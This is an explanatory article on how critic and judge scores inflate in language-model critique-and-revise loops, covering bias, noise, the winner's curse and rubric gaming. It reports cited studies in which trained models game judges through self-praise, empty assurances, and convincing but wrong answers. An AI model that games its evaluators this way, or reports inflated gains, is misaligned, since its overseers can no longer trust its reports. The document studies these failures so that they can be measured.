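# Telling real improvement from critic-score inflation in critique-and-revise loops

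## How a critique-and-revise loop works and what its scores are used for

A critique-and-revise loop is a way to improve a language model's text without retraining the model. A model writes a draft, a model lists the draft's faults, and a model rewrites the draft to address them. The cycle then repeats with the new draft. Often a single model does all three steps under different instructions.

The critic is the model that comments on a draft and usually scores it. The reviser is the model that rewrites the draft. A round is one critique followed by one revision, and the first draft counts as round 0. The critic score is the number or pass/fail verdict that the critic gives a draft, and it usually goes up over several rounds.

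### One loop on a short text

Suppose a town library asks a model to write a short notice for its members. The request includes three facts: the library will close from 3 to 14 March, builders are repairing the roof, and members can leave books in the box on Mill Street. The draft at round 0 reads, "The library will close for part of March. We apologise for any inconvenience." The critic, instructed to judge clarity, completeness and tone, gives the draft 5 out of ten, noting that it lacks exact dates and a place for returns.

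The reviser receives the request, the draft and the critique, and writes: "The library will close from 3 to 14 March while builders repair the roof. Please return books to the box on Mill Street." The critic gives this a score of 8 and comments that the tone is a little cold. In the next round the reviser writes: "We are excited to be creating a safer, brighter library for you! We will close from 3 to 14 March, and you can return books to the box on Mill Street. Thank you for your wonderful support." The critic gives this a 9.

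The critic score rose in both rounds, from 5 to 8 to 9. The notice contained none of the three requested facts in full at round 0, all three after the first round, and only two after the second, which dropped the mention of the roof. Members may prefer the friendlier notice, in which case the extra point is fair, or the critic may overrate cheerful wording. The scores would look the same either way, so in any loop of this kind, a rising score is not enough to tell how the text has changed. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that critic scores and human ratings diverged in a loop that edited essays.

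### Judges, rubrics and comparisons

A critic is one kind of language-model judge, which is a language model instructed to assess text. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "judge" for an evaluator that isn't guaranteed to be right and "verifier" for one that is. The clearest example of a verifier is a program that checks formal proofs, because any proof it accepts is valid. A judge's verdict on an essay is also model output, so it is as fallible as the essay.

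The survey also defines self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". Chen and colleagues trace the failures they catalogue to this dependence on an evaluator. On its own, the definition is too broad for a loop whose evaluator is its own critic, because any rise in the critic's score would count as improvement. A real gain is a rise in the quality the task was meant to achieve, regardless of the critic's score. In the library's case, that means members know when the doors close and where to take their books.

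Critics often use a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring drafts. The rubric in Pan and colleagues' essay experiment had four criteria: conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth of ideas, vividness of detail, and style. The critic scored the draft on each criterion from 1 to 10, then gave it an overall score on the same scale, along with written comments and suggestions. It also received sample essays with scores to anchor its use of the scale. The reviser used the same rubric. In every run, the same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, was both critic and reviser.

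Instead of scoring each draft, a judge can also read two drafts side by side and pick the better one. This pairwise comparison doesn't need a stable scale, since the judge never has to decide what a 7 is. But the result is only relative, so a draft can beat its predecessor when both are bad.

### Where the loop comes from

Chen and colleagues credit the standard cycle of generating, critiquing and revising to two methods from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion. In Self-Refine, which Aman Madaan and colleagues designed, a single model writes, comments on its own output and rewrites it, with no additional training. They tested it on seven tasks, including dialogue replies, maths problems, code optimisation and inventing acronyms, and reported gains of 5 to 40 percentage points over the same models answering in one go.

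The researchers measured those gains with an obvious metric where a task had one, such as the share of maths problems solved. For open-ended text, human annotators or GPT-4 chose between the one-step answer and the refined one. The headline figures therefore did not come from the model's feedback on its own drafts, although GPT-4 was both the refining model and the judge in part of the work.

A few months before Self-Refine, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic used the same cycle in *Constitutional AI* for the narrower purpose of making an assistant less harmful without human labels of harm. They started with a model that had been trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. They then give the model a fixed instruction to identify what is harmful in its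 reply, and it answers that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Next they instruct it to rewrite the reply, and it advises against the hacking. The rewritten reply has the same format as the original, so the cycle can repeat. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds per prompt and drew one of 16 written principles at random for each round.

This cycle uses no scores, because the critique is only text. Bai and colleagues measured the effect of the revisions with preference models, which learn from many human pairwise choices to score a single text. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell. The researchers cautioned that such scores become less reliable at the high end. When they read samples themselves, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content and that later improvements were harder to see. They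 also found that the critiques often contained inaccurate or overstated criticisms, even though the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals, so a sensible-looking critique is at best indirect evidence about the revision that follows it.

### The four jobs of a critic score

Constitutional AI kept its scores out of the loop. Many loops do not, and there a critic score can do up to four jobs:

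- **Steering.** The reviser sees the score along with the comments and writes towards a higher one.
- **Choosing.** The loop keeps the draft with the best score and discards the others.
- **Stopping.** The loop ends when the score reaches a threshold or no longer rises. Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Refine-n-Judge*, use a pairwise version of this rule and end the loop once the model prefers the old answer to the new one.
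- **Reporting.** The rise from round 0 to the last round becomes the evidence that the loop worked.

Research loops differ a good deal in how they assign these jobs. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, built a benchmark to measure how an AI agent's stored memories distort its use of tools. Its loop refined test scenarios, and a judge scored each version from 1 to 5 on how much distortion it caused.

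| Loop | Steering | Choosing | Stopping | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Critic's comments and scores | No choice: each new essay replaces the last | After five rounds | Human ratings set beside critic scores |
| Bai and colleagues | Written critique without a score | No choice: revisions from every round go into training | After four rounds | Preference models that learned from human choices; crowdworkers for the trained models |
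| *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* | Judge score | Judge score: the first attempt to reach the scenario's highest score | After four attempts | An objective rate of degradation in the agents |

In the tool-drift benchmark, the mean judge score over 105 scenarios rose from 1.86 for the unrefined versions to 3.37 after one refinement, and then to 3.69 and 3.88. The paper describes these scores as the signal the loop optimised and bases its main results on the objective rate instead.

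Using the critic's score for all four jobs saves the money or time that another measure would require. But suppose the critic in the library example does overrate cheerful wording. When its score guides revision, the reviser makes the notice more cheerful. When the score is used to choose between drafts, the loop keeps the cheerful notice over the more complete one from the previous round. If the loop is set to stop at a score of 9, it continues past the more complete notice and stops at the cheerful one. The library then hears that its notice improved from 5 to 9. The same error has affected all four decisions, and the loop never received any information that could have exposed it.

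Random variation in a critic's scores can also inflate the reported results, even if the critic has no fixed bias. The loop is more likely to keep a draft that gets a lucky high score, and it then reports that score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, observe that loops often use the same score to choose which drafts to keep and to show progress in their logs.

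Some of the critic's jobs are easier to move elsewhere than others. Steering has to stay with the critic in some form, because a critique-and-revise loop requires the reviser to receive critiques. Reporting is the easiest to move. It needs an independent measure, meaning any assessment of the drafts that is kept out of the loop, such as a hidden answer key, an outside judge or human readers. Moving only the reporting leaves the critic's errors in the text, but it gives people a chance to notice them.

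### How an inflated score reaches the next model

One overrated notice does little harm if nobody spots the error, but the harm grows when developers train on what the loop produces. The most direct way to do this is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Bai and colleagues applied their cycle to 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, then fine-tuned a model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The trained model then writes in the revised manner from the start, without any critique. That makes the method attractive, but it teaches bad habits just as well. A model trained on thousands of cheerful library notices will write cheerful notices at round 0, before any revision, and the same critic will give them high scores.

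Some training methods use the scores as well as the drafts. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a self-rewarding set-up in which a model answers a prompt, scores its own answer from 0 to 5 against a rubric and then trains on the scored answers. This pulls the model towards its own criteria for a good answer, including any mistaken ones.

The other main route uses a reward, a number that training increases by adjusting the model's weights. In the second stage of Constitutional AI, a model reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the less harmful one according to a written principle. A preference model learns from these choices and from human choices about helpfulness, and its score becomes the reward. As an outside measure, crowdworkers compared assistants in open conversation, and they found the ones trained this way more harmless than those trained with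 human feedback alone. But Bai and colleagues also found that too much training against this reward produced replies that were overly harsh, or that ended in stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". One would expect such replies when training keeps raising a score after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving.

Chen and colleagues note that the same signal can be used to rank candidate answers while a model is in use and to fine-tune the model afterwards, and that several systems do both. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes evaluation as the trigger for the next iteration, in which new training data targets the weaknesses the last evaluation found. In such a system, an error in even the final evaluation affects what the next model learns.

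Developers can check critiques before training on them. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) has a model write both answers and critiques of those answers, but a critique enters the training data only if it passes a correctness test against known answers. This works for questions with an answer key. For open-ended writing, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) considers several rewards for training a critic. One scores the critique alone, on qualities such as specificity and actionability, so a critic could earn it with advice that reads well but doesn't improve the response. Another scores the revision. A judge sees the instruction, the first response and the revised response, but not the critique, and gives 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if the two are about equal and 0 if it is worse.

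This second reward comes close to measuring the right thing and is clearly better than grading the critique alone, but the judge is still a model. Once training pushes the critic to earn that judge's approval, the judge is part of the loop, and checking whether the revisions really improved requires a different measure.

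## What a rising critic score can consist of

A critic's score for a draft depends on how good the draft is, on how far the critic tends to misjudge drafts of that kind, and on chance. One can write it as a sum:

critic score = quality + bias + noise

Quality is the score the draft deserves on the critic's scale. Bias is the average score the critic would give over many scorings of the same draft, minus the quality. Noise is the difference between a single score and that average. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) split a judge's score into the same three parts in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which studies reinforcement learning, or training on a reward.

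Subtracting the score at round 0 from the score at a later round gives:

rise in critic score = change in quality + change in bias + change in noise

In the library's case, the critic's score for the notice rose from 5 to 9. If we ignore noise and suppose that the first draft deserved a 4 and the last a 6, the real gain in quality is 2 points. The critic overrated the notice by 1 point at round 0, which is its leniency, and by 3 points at the end. The other 2 points of the reported rise are therefore inflation, the part not matched by a rise in quality. If quality had fallen, the whole rise would have been inflation, and the growth in bias would also have hidden the loss.

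A critic that adds three points to every draft is useless for telling whether a text is good enough, but it still measures improvement accurately, because the extra points cancel when one score is subtracted from another. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports figures that separate this constant leniency from growth in bias. Models translated from Yoruba into English and revised their translations for ten rounds, each acting as its own critic. A graduate student then scored samples from rounds 0 and 10 on the same scale, which runs from −25 to 0. GPT-3.5 was a much more lenient critic than GPT-4, but its bias grew by only 2.3 points, from 19.6 to 21.9, while GPT-4's grew by 6.5, from 8.1 to 14.6. This may be partly because GPT-3.5's bias had less room to grow, at most 5.4 points on a 25-point scale.

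Wang and colleagues reserve the term "reward hacking" for cases where bias grows while quality stays level or falls. Inflation is the broader term, because it can accompany a real gain. Since nobody can observe true quality directly, they built a judge with a known bias. One model scored each answer against a rubric, and the answer earned a bonus if a second model found a particular irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight set-ups, the total kept climbing while the rubric score levelled off or fell. After training with the self-praise bonus, a model scored 36.1 on a set of health questions, against 47.4 for one trained without it. The rubric score also came from a model, so the experiment measures the bias the researchers added but not the first model's own bias.

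### Noise, and a change of critic

The noise term is the easiest to measure, because it only requires scoring the same draft repeatedly. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports such a test with 12 judge models and ten scores per response. At least a fifth of the scores differed from the judge's most frequent score for that response.

A change in score is noisier than a single score because it includes the noise in both scores. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points around its average, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of about 0.7. A one-point rise on one draft is then weak evidence of anything other than noise. Averaged over several hundred drafts, the noise largely cancels, unless the loop keeps drafts because noise raised their scores.

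Bias does not cancel in this way. *CyclicJudge* (2026) separates random noise from lasting differences between judges and finds that those differences account for most of the variation in benchmark scores at default settings. More capable models reduced the noise but not the differences.

The subtraction also assumes that the same critic scored both drafts. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, point out that replacing the judge can change a score even when the responses stay the same. A provider's model update halfway through a run would therefore change the bias term, and a new rubric or new sample essays could too. The remedy is to rescore the round 0 draft with the later critic before comparing.

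### Why more scores cannot separate quality from bias

Repeated scoring reveals noise, but it can't separate quality from bias, because the observer sees only their sum. One could try to remove the bias statistically. If a judge likes cheerful notices, for example, one could fit a model that includes a bonus for cheerfulness, estimate the bonus from many pairwise comparisons, and subtract it.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that the comparisons cannot determine such a bonus. Suppose the judge's choices imply that the cheerful notice is 2 points ahead of the plain one. The cheerful notice could be 2 points better with no bonus, equally good with a bonus of 2, or a point worse with a bonus of 3. All three possibilities predict the same choices. More comparisons give a more precise estimate of the 2-point lead, but they don't show how much of it is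 bonus. Across 48 sets of real verdicts, the researchers found that 26 times as many comparisons gave no more information about the split between quality and bonus. A method that still produces a "debiased" score takes that split from its own starting assumptions.

Escaping this requires information from outside the verdicts, such as trusted labels for some of the drafts. Another way is to write the same content in two styles, so that any preference between the versions must come from the style. In such pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time. This method works for factual answers, but using it for the library notice would mean assuming that a warm tone has no value to members, which is what's in doubt.

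Consistency doesn't prove accuracy either. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdict on every item. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, although the judge got 4.7% of items wrong. Nearly all its errors were mistaken acceptances. It accepted 10.4% of the items missing from the answers and rejected 0.1% of those present.

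### When the critic only passes or fails a draft

For pass/fail verdicts, error rates like Zhu's take the place of the bias term. Take a batch of answers that are either right or wrong. Accuracy is the share that are right, and the pass rate is the share that the critic accepts. The true-positive rate is the share of right answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Every accepted answer is either right or wrong, so the pass rate is the sum of two products:

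pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Suppose a loop revises 100 answers, of which 50 are right before and after. The critic accepts 90% of the right ones throughout. It accepts 30% of the wrong ones at round 0 and 70% by the last round.

| | Round 0 | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 50 |
| Right answers accepted | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 15 | 35 |
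| Pass rate | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Gap between pass rate and accuracy | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The pass rate rises by 0.20 with no real gain. The gap at round 0, 0.10, is leniency, and the other 0.20 is inflation.

Suppose instead that the loop really helps, raising accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 while the critic's error rates stay at their round 0 values. The pass rate becomes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. The useless loop reached 0.80, so someone choosing by pass rate would pick it over the useful one. In the useful loop, the gap between pass rate and accuracy also shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02, because fewer wrong answers are left for the critic to accept. With pass/fail verdicts, the amount by which a critic overrates answers can therefore change even when the critic doesn't.

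If both error rates stay fixed, and the critic accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, only a rise in accuracy can raise the expected pass rate. Inflation therefore requires a change in the error rates. They can change even when the critic doesn't, because the false-positive rate depends on the wrong answers as well as on the critic. For example, a reviser can make the same critic accept a wrong sum more often by giving it neater working and a more confident last line. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that a frozen judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 as training changed the answers.

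This limits a well-known correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the pass-rate formula to the statistics of imperfect tests, where Rogan and Gladen turned it round in 1978 to recover the true share from the observed one:

accuracy = (pass rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

With the round 0 figures from the table, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5, which is correct. But applying the round 0 error rates to the last round gives (0.80 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60, or about 0.83. The "corrected" accuracy has risen by about 0.33 although no answer improved. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies the assumption behind reusing error rates, which is that the judge errs equally on the outputs of different models. In a loop, the judge's error rates must also stay the same from one round to the next.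 Measuring them again at the last round gives the right answer, (0.80 − 0.70) ÷ 0.20 = 0.5. However, the smaller divisor makes this estimate more sensitive to errors in the pass rate. An error of 0.02 changes it by 0.10, compared with about 0.03 at round 0.

### Why weak performers are the most exposed

Subtracting accuracy from the pass rate and rearranging gives the gap:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × (1 − true-positive rate)

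The gap grows when the critic accepts wrong answers and shrinks when it rejects right ones. It is largest, at 1 − accuracy, when the critic accepts every answer. Zhou derives this maximum and describes it as the model's room for error.

The gap can be at most 0.05 for a model that gets 95% of its answers right, but as large as 0.80 for one that gets 20% right. If the critic's false-positive rate rises by 0.4, the pass rate rises by 0.02 for the first model and by 0.32 for the second. Weak models on hard tasks are therefore the most exposed to score inflation, and they are also the ones for which people most want a loop to work.

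A ceiling only limits how large the gap can be, since a critic that rejects all wrong answers leaves no positive gap at any accuracy. It also applies to the whole gap, including the part due to the critic's leniency. In Zhou's main maths experiment, the gap ended at 0.735, near its ceiling of about 0.79, but it was already 0.507 before training started.

Graded scores similarly limit how much a critic can overrate a draft. On a scale that stops at 10, a critic can overrate a draft worth 3 by up to 7 points, but a draft worth 9 by only 1. Inflation can therefore account for more of a rising score when the text is poor.

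### Critics and raters that err in the other direction

These definitions are simple to apply when the critic scores too high and the quality is known, but harder when the critic scores too low at first and then becomes accurate. Xu, Zhu and colleagues give an example that uses one Yoruba sentence, about mice that used to have diabetes. GPT-4 translated and revised it twice with its own critiques, then did the same with critiques from InstructScore, an automatic judge given a reference translation.

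| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as critic: critic score | −11 | −10 | 0 |
| GPT-4 as critic: human score | −11 | −12 | −11 |
| InstructScore as critic: critic score | −10 | −6 | −1 |
| InstructScore as critic: human score | −11 | −2 | −1 |

With GPT-4 as critic, the revisions replaced "currently" with "presently" and "clarified" with "elaborated", but they left in the false claim that the animals developed diabetes, when they had recovered from it. The critic score rose by 11 points and the human score did not rise, so the whole increase is inflation.

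InstructScore was 4 points too harsh at round 1 and exactly right at round 2. Between those rounds its score rose by 5 while the human score rose by 1, so 4 of the 5 points are inflation even though the final score is accurate. Inflation describes the claimed improvement, not the final level. Someone could rely on the final score to decide whether to publish the last translation, but the 5-point rise would badly mislead them about whether the second round was worthwhile. Measured from round 0, the same critic understated the gain, giving 9 points against 10. It is safer to report the bias at both ends than the change alone.

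A critic can also score unrevised drafts too low in general. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares a model judge with one human rater on code that a language model had tidied. The two largely agreed on which versions were better, but the improvement was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores, and almost all the disagreement concerned the unrevised code. If the human was right, nearly two-thirds of the judge's improvement is inflation. But the comparison covers only 20 pairs, and nobody had validated either the judge or the rater, so the human may have scored the unrevised code too generously.

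Human raters can be wrong. For example, an essay might claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The critic objects, the reviser corrects the claim, and the critic score rises from 5 to 7. A rater who believes the myth lowers the score from 5 to 4. The critic's and rater's scores now differ by 3 points, which looks like inflation even though the essay has improved. The rater's score is only an estimate of the essay's true quality, with its own bias and noise, so the measured gap is the critic's error minus the rater's error. Finding out which of them is wrong requires evidence that depends on neither, in this case a reference work on astronomy.

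If the task were to write something funny, quality would mean how readers react, so a rater who did not laugh would not be mistaken about a fact. The rater could still be inattentive or unlike the intended readers.

### Revisions that satisfy the wording

A revision can also get credit for a criterion without supplying the content it requires. Suppose the library's rubric requires the notice to explain how to return books, and the reviser adds, "We have made returning your books as easy as possible." The critic gives credit, even though the notice still doesn't tell members about the box on Mill Street. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for a high score on a criterion given for empty assurances or generic advice when the required content is entirely absent. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists related errors, such as full credit for half of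 a two-part requirement, credit for a claim that the text only implies, and credit for being on the right topic.

This is inflation by the rubric's own standard, so showing it doesn't require a theory of good writing. One can test for it by deleting the passage that supposedly earns the credit. If the score on that criterion doesn't fall, the passage did not earn it. *MetaRubric* reports that credit can remain after such deletions.

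If the rubric instead asks only that the notice "mention returns", the critic has applied it correctly, because the new sentence does mention them. The fault is then in the rubric, which doesn't fully capture what the notice is supposed to do. A score can therefore misrepresent quality either because the critic misapplies the rubric or because the rubric doesn't match the task. A more careful critic fixes only the first problem.

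### Better grammar, less voice

Some revisions make a text better in one respect and worse in another. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to improve 300 personal stories, many of them from online forums. All three models shifted 13 measures of style in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by only 32%. The study measured how the style changed, but no readers judged whether the stories had become worse.

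The loss can extend to meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave models student essays on self-driving cars, with expert feedback, and in one condition asked only for grammar corrections. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". The corrected version kept the conclusion but changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is grammatical but no longer supports the conclusion.

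Suppose a revision raises grammar by 4 points and lowers voice by 2, and the critic, which gives voice little weight, raises its score by 3. For a job application, where grammar might count for 80% of quality and voice for 20%, quality rises by 2.8, so the critic's score change is nearly accurate. For a memoir with the weights reversed, quality falls by 0.8, so the whole rise is inflation. The text and the critic score are identical in both cases. Quality depends on what the text is for, so someone has to state its purpose before anyone can calculate inflation.

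Even a weighted sum may be the wrong way to combine scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that the usual sum lets a response make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. Better punctuation doesn't make up for a reversed argument, so a reversal should count as a failure whatever the other scores are.

Asking the writer doesn't always settle the weights. In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write an essay, some with access to a language model. Those who relied on it heavily rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote without a model rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. A loop that aims at satisfaction would score those essays differently from one that aims at the writer's voice, even though the same writer has both aims.

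### When nobody agrees on the standard

Careful readers may disagree about a text. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several reasons why human ratings differ. Raters may interpret the task differently or lose attention, or they may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable but have to pick one because the form allows only one answer. To avoid forced choices, the researchers propose letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected.

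Adding raters reduces the noise from lapses of attention but doesn't remove differences in interpretation. Inflation can still be defined separately for each standard. Suppose the critic score for the library notice rises by 3 points. By the standard of members who want only the facts, quality rose by 1 point, so inflation is 2 points. By the standard of members who also value warmth, quality rose by 2 points, so inflation is 1 point. At least 1 point of the rise is inflation by either standard, and one can report that without choosing between them.

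If the second group thought quality had risen by the full 3 points, inflation would be zero by their standard and 2 points by the other group's. Averaging the groups would give a single figure, but the average is itself a standard, which weights each group by its share of the raters. If nobody can state a standard, inflation is undefined because there is no value for quality to subtract from the score. Evaluators can still measure the noise and report that the critic's score rose. They must choose the standard before round 0, because someone who chooses it after reading the revisions can usually find one by which the whole rise was real.

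## Score gains that come from keeping the best-scored draft

Suppose a model writes eight versions of the library notice that all deserve a 6, and the critic scores each one once. The critic has no bias, but its scores have random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The loop keeps the version with the highest score, and that score will average about 7.4. If the first draft also deserved a 6 and got one, the recorded gain will average about 1.4 points, even though the notice is no better.

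The selection effect is the overstatement that arises when a loop keeps the draft with the highest noisy score and reports that score.

### The size of the overstatement

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the object is worth. Hu and Tang work out its size for self-improvement loops, assuming that both the real differences between candidates and the noise follow normal distributions:

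overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

- **σ** is the spread of the scores, meaning the standard deviation of the scores of the drafts in one batch.
- **h²** is the share of the score variance that is real, meaning the variance of the drafts' true values divided by σ².
- **κ** is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), where K is the number of drafts. It is about 1.03 for four drafts, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen.

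On average, the best-scored draft scores σ × κ above the mean of its batch. Only the share h² of that lead reflects real quality, and the rest is luck. The full formula also adds the average of any error that all the candidates share, such as an unluckily low score for the draft they are compared with. With fresh scores, that average is zero.

If eight drafts have scores out of 100 with a standard deviation of 5 points, and half the variance reflects real differences in quality, the best-scored draft leads the average by 5 × 1.42 = 7.1 points. About half of that lead, 3.6 points, is real, and the rest is overstatement. Choosing that draft is still worthwhile, but reporting a gain of 7.1 points is an error.

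The overstatement would be 1.4 points with two drafts and 4.4 points with sixteen. With eight drafts, scoring each one four times and averaging the scores would cut the overstatement to 1.1 points. Averaging would also raise the real lead to 4.5 points, because the loop would pick the better drafts more reliably.

Half may be too high a guess for the real share. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared GPT-5's scores for four answers to each of 5,000 prompts with reference scores supplied with the data. The correlation was 0.47 over all answers, but much of that came from prompts on which every answer was good or every answer was poor. A loop has to choose among answers to the same prompt, and there the correlation was only 0.27. Squaring 0.27 gives a real share of about 0.07, which would make 6.6 of the 7.1 points in the example overstatement.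 Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect choices would have achieved.

Two-thirds of the pairs got identical scores, which was part of the problem. In a separate test, asking GPT-5 directly which of two answers was better raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%.

### How harmful revisions get accepted

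Many loops write one revision per round and keep it only if it scores higher than the current draft. This rule can keep a revision just because noise raised its score. Suppose every revision makes the text 2 points worse, and the noise in the score change has a standard deviation of 2 points. About 16% of the revisions will still score higher than the current draft. By Hu and Tang's formula for this case, noise adds an average of 3.1 points to the revisions that pass, so they appear to gain 1.1 points on average even though each makes the text 2 points worse.

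Over 20 rounds with fresh scores each time, the loop would accept about three such revisions. The text would lose about 6 points, while the log would list three improvements. Writing four revisions per round and testing the best one makes this worse. If the errors in their scores are independent, about half of all rounds would end with a harmful revision accepted. Hu and Tang prove in general that when all proposals are equally harmful, more candidates per round lead to more harmful acceptances, each recorded as a gain.

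### Tests on loops that rewrite instructions

Hu and Tang's own loops revise a model's instruction rather than a text. In each round, a model sees the current instruction and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new instructions. The loop tests these on a small set of questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang also tested the instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used.

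A fixed program marks every answer right or wrong, so there are no critic preferences for the loop to exploit. The noise comes from the small number of questions, whereas in a loop that revises one text it comes from the critic's scores. The formula is the same, but these experiments don't show how large the noise is in a text loop.

After the first round, most rewrites did harm, and only 4 to 39% improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. In the main study, whose hypotheses the researchers fixed in advance, loops that selected instructions using 16 questions ended with scores 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on the 600 questions. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

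The formula predicted the average well. For rewrites accepted in the first round on 16 questions, the mean overstatement was 9.1 points, against a predicted 9.0. The formula was less reliable for single tasks. On Banking77, it predicted 7.0 points, but the observed overstatement was 12.9.

The same thing happened with Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model that started from an already competent instruction, and with GEPA and MIPROv2, two existing programs that search for better instructions. The table gives average gains in percentage points.

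| Method and task | Reported, 16 questions | Real, 16 questions | Reported, 256 questions | Real, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B loop, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B loop, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

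A larger test set made every method's reported gains more accurate, but it didn't always produce a better instruction. GEPA's real gains were about the same with either set, because the small set left enough of the budget to try many more candidates. A search can therefore find a better instruction even when its reported gain is inflated, as GEPA's did on TREC.

### Lock-in and stricter acceptance rules

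A lucky score can also block later improvements. Suppose the kept notice deserves a 6 but scored 8, and the loop stores that 8. A revision that deserves a 7 will usually score below 8, and the loop will reject it. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It can arise in their loops because every round uses the same questions, so a lucky instruction keeps its advantage.

The evidence fits this account but doesn't prove it. On 16 questions, when a rewrite replaced an already selected instruction, its measured gain was too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points given by the formula for fresh questions. An inflated score for the earlier instruction would have this effect, because it would make the new gain look smaller.

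Lock-in may protect a loop whose proposals are mostly bad. In one small test with three runs, drawing new questions every round raised the number of accepted rewrites from 16 to 33. The share of accepted rewrites that did harm rose from 25% to 39%, and the final real gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4. This is a reason to be careful about rescoring a text loop's current draft every round while still accepting any apparent rise.

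The obvious response is to accept a revision only if its score rises by some minimum amount. If the errors are independent, the best threshold for a single decision is the average loss from a revision, multiplied by the noise variance and divided by the variance of the revisions' true effects. For example, if revisions lose 2 points on average and the noise variance is twice the variance of true effects, the loop should accept a revision only if it scores at least 4 points higher. Hu and Tang estimated these quantities from pilot runs and tested the resulting rule in isolated decisions on 16 new questions. The rule did better than accepting any rise by 0.77 points per decision.

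The advantage disappeared over whole runs. The calibrated rule ended 2.1 points below simple acceptance, a difference that could be chance. A rule that chose a rewrite on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below. A conventional significance test did much worse on TREC, by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger. The test was too strict for 16 questions. In eight runs with the smaller model, it accepted two rewrites, while simple acceptance accepted 22, so it missed most of the real gains.

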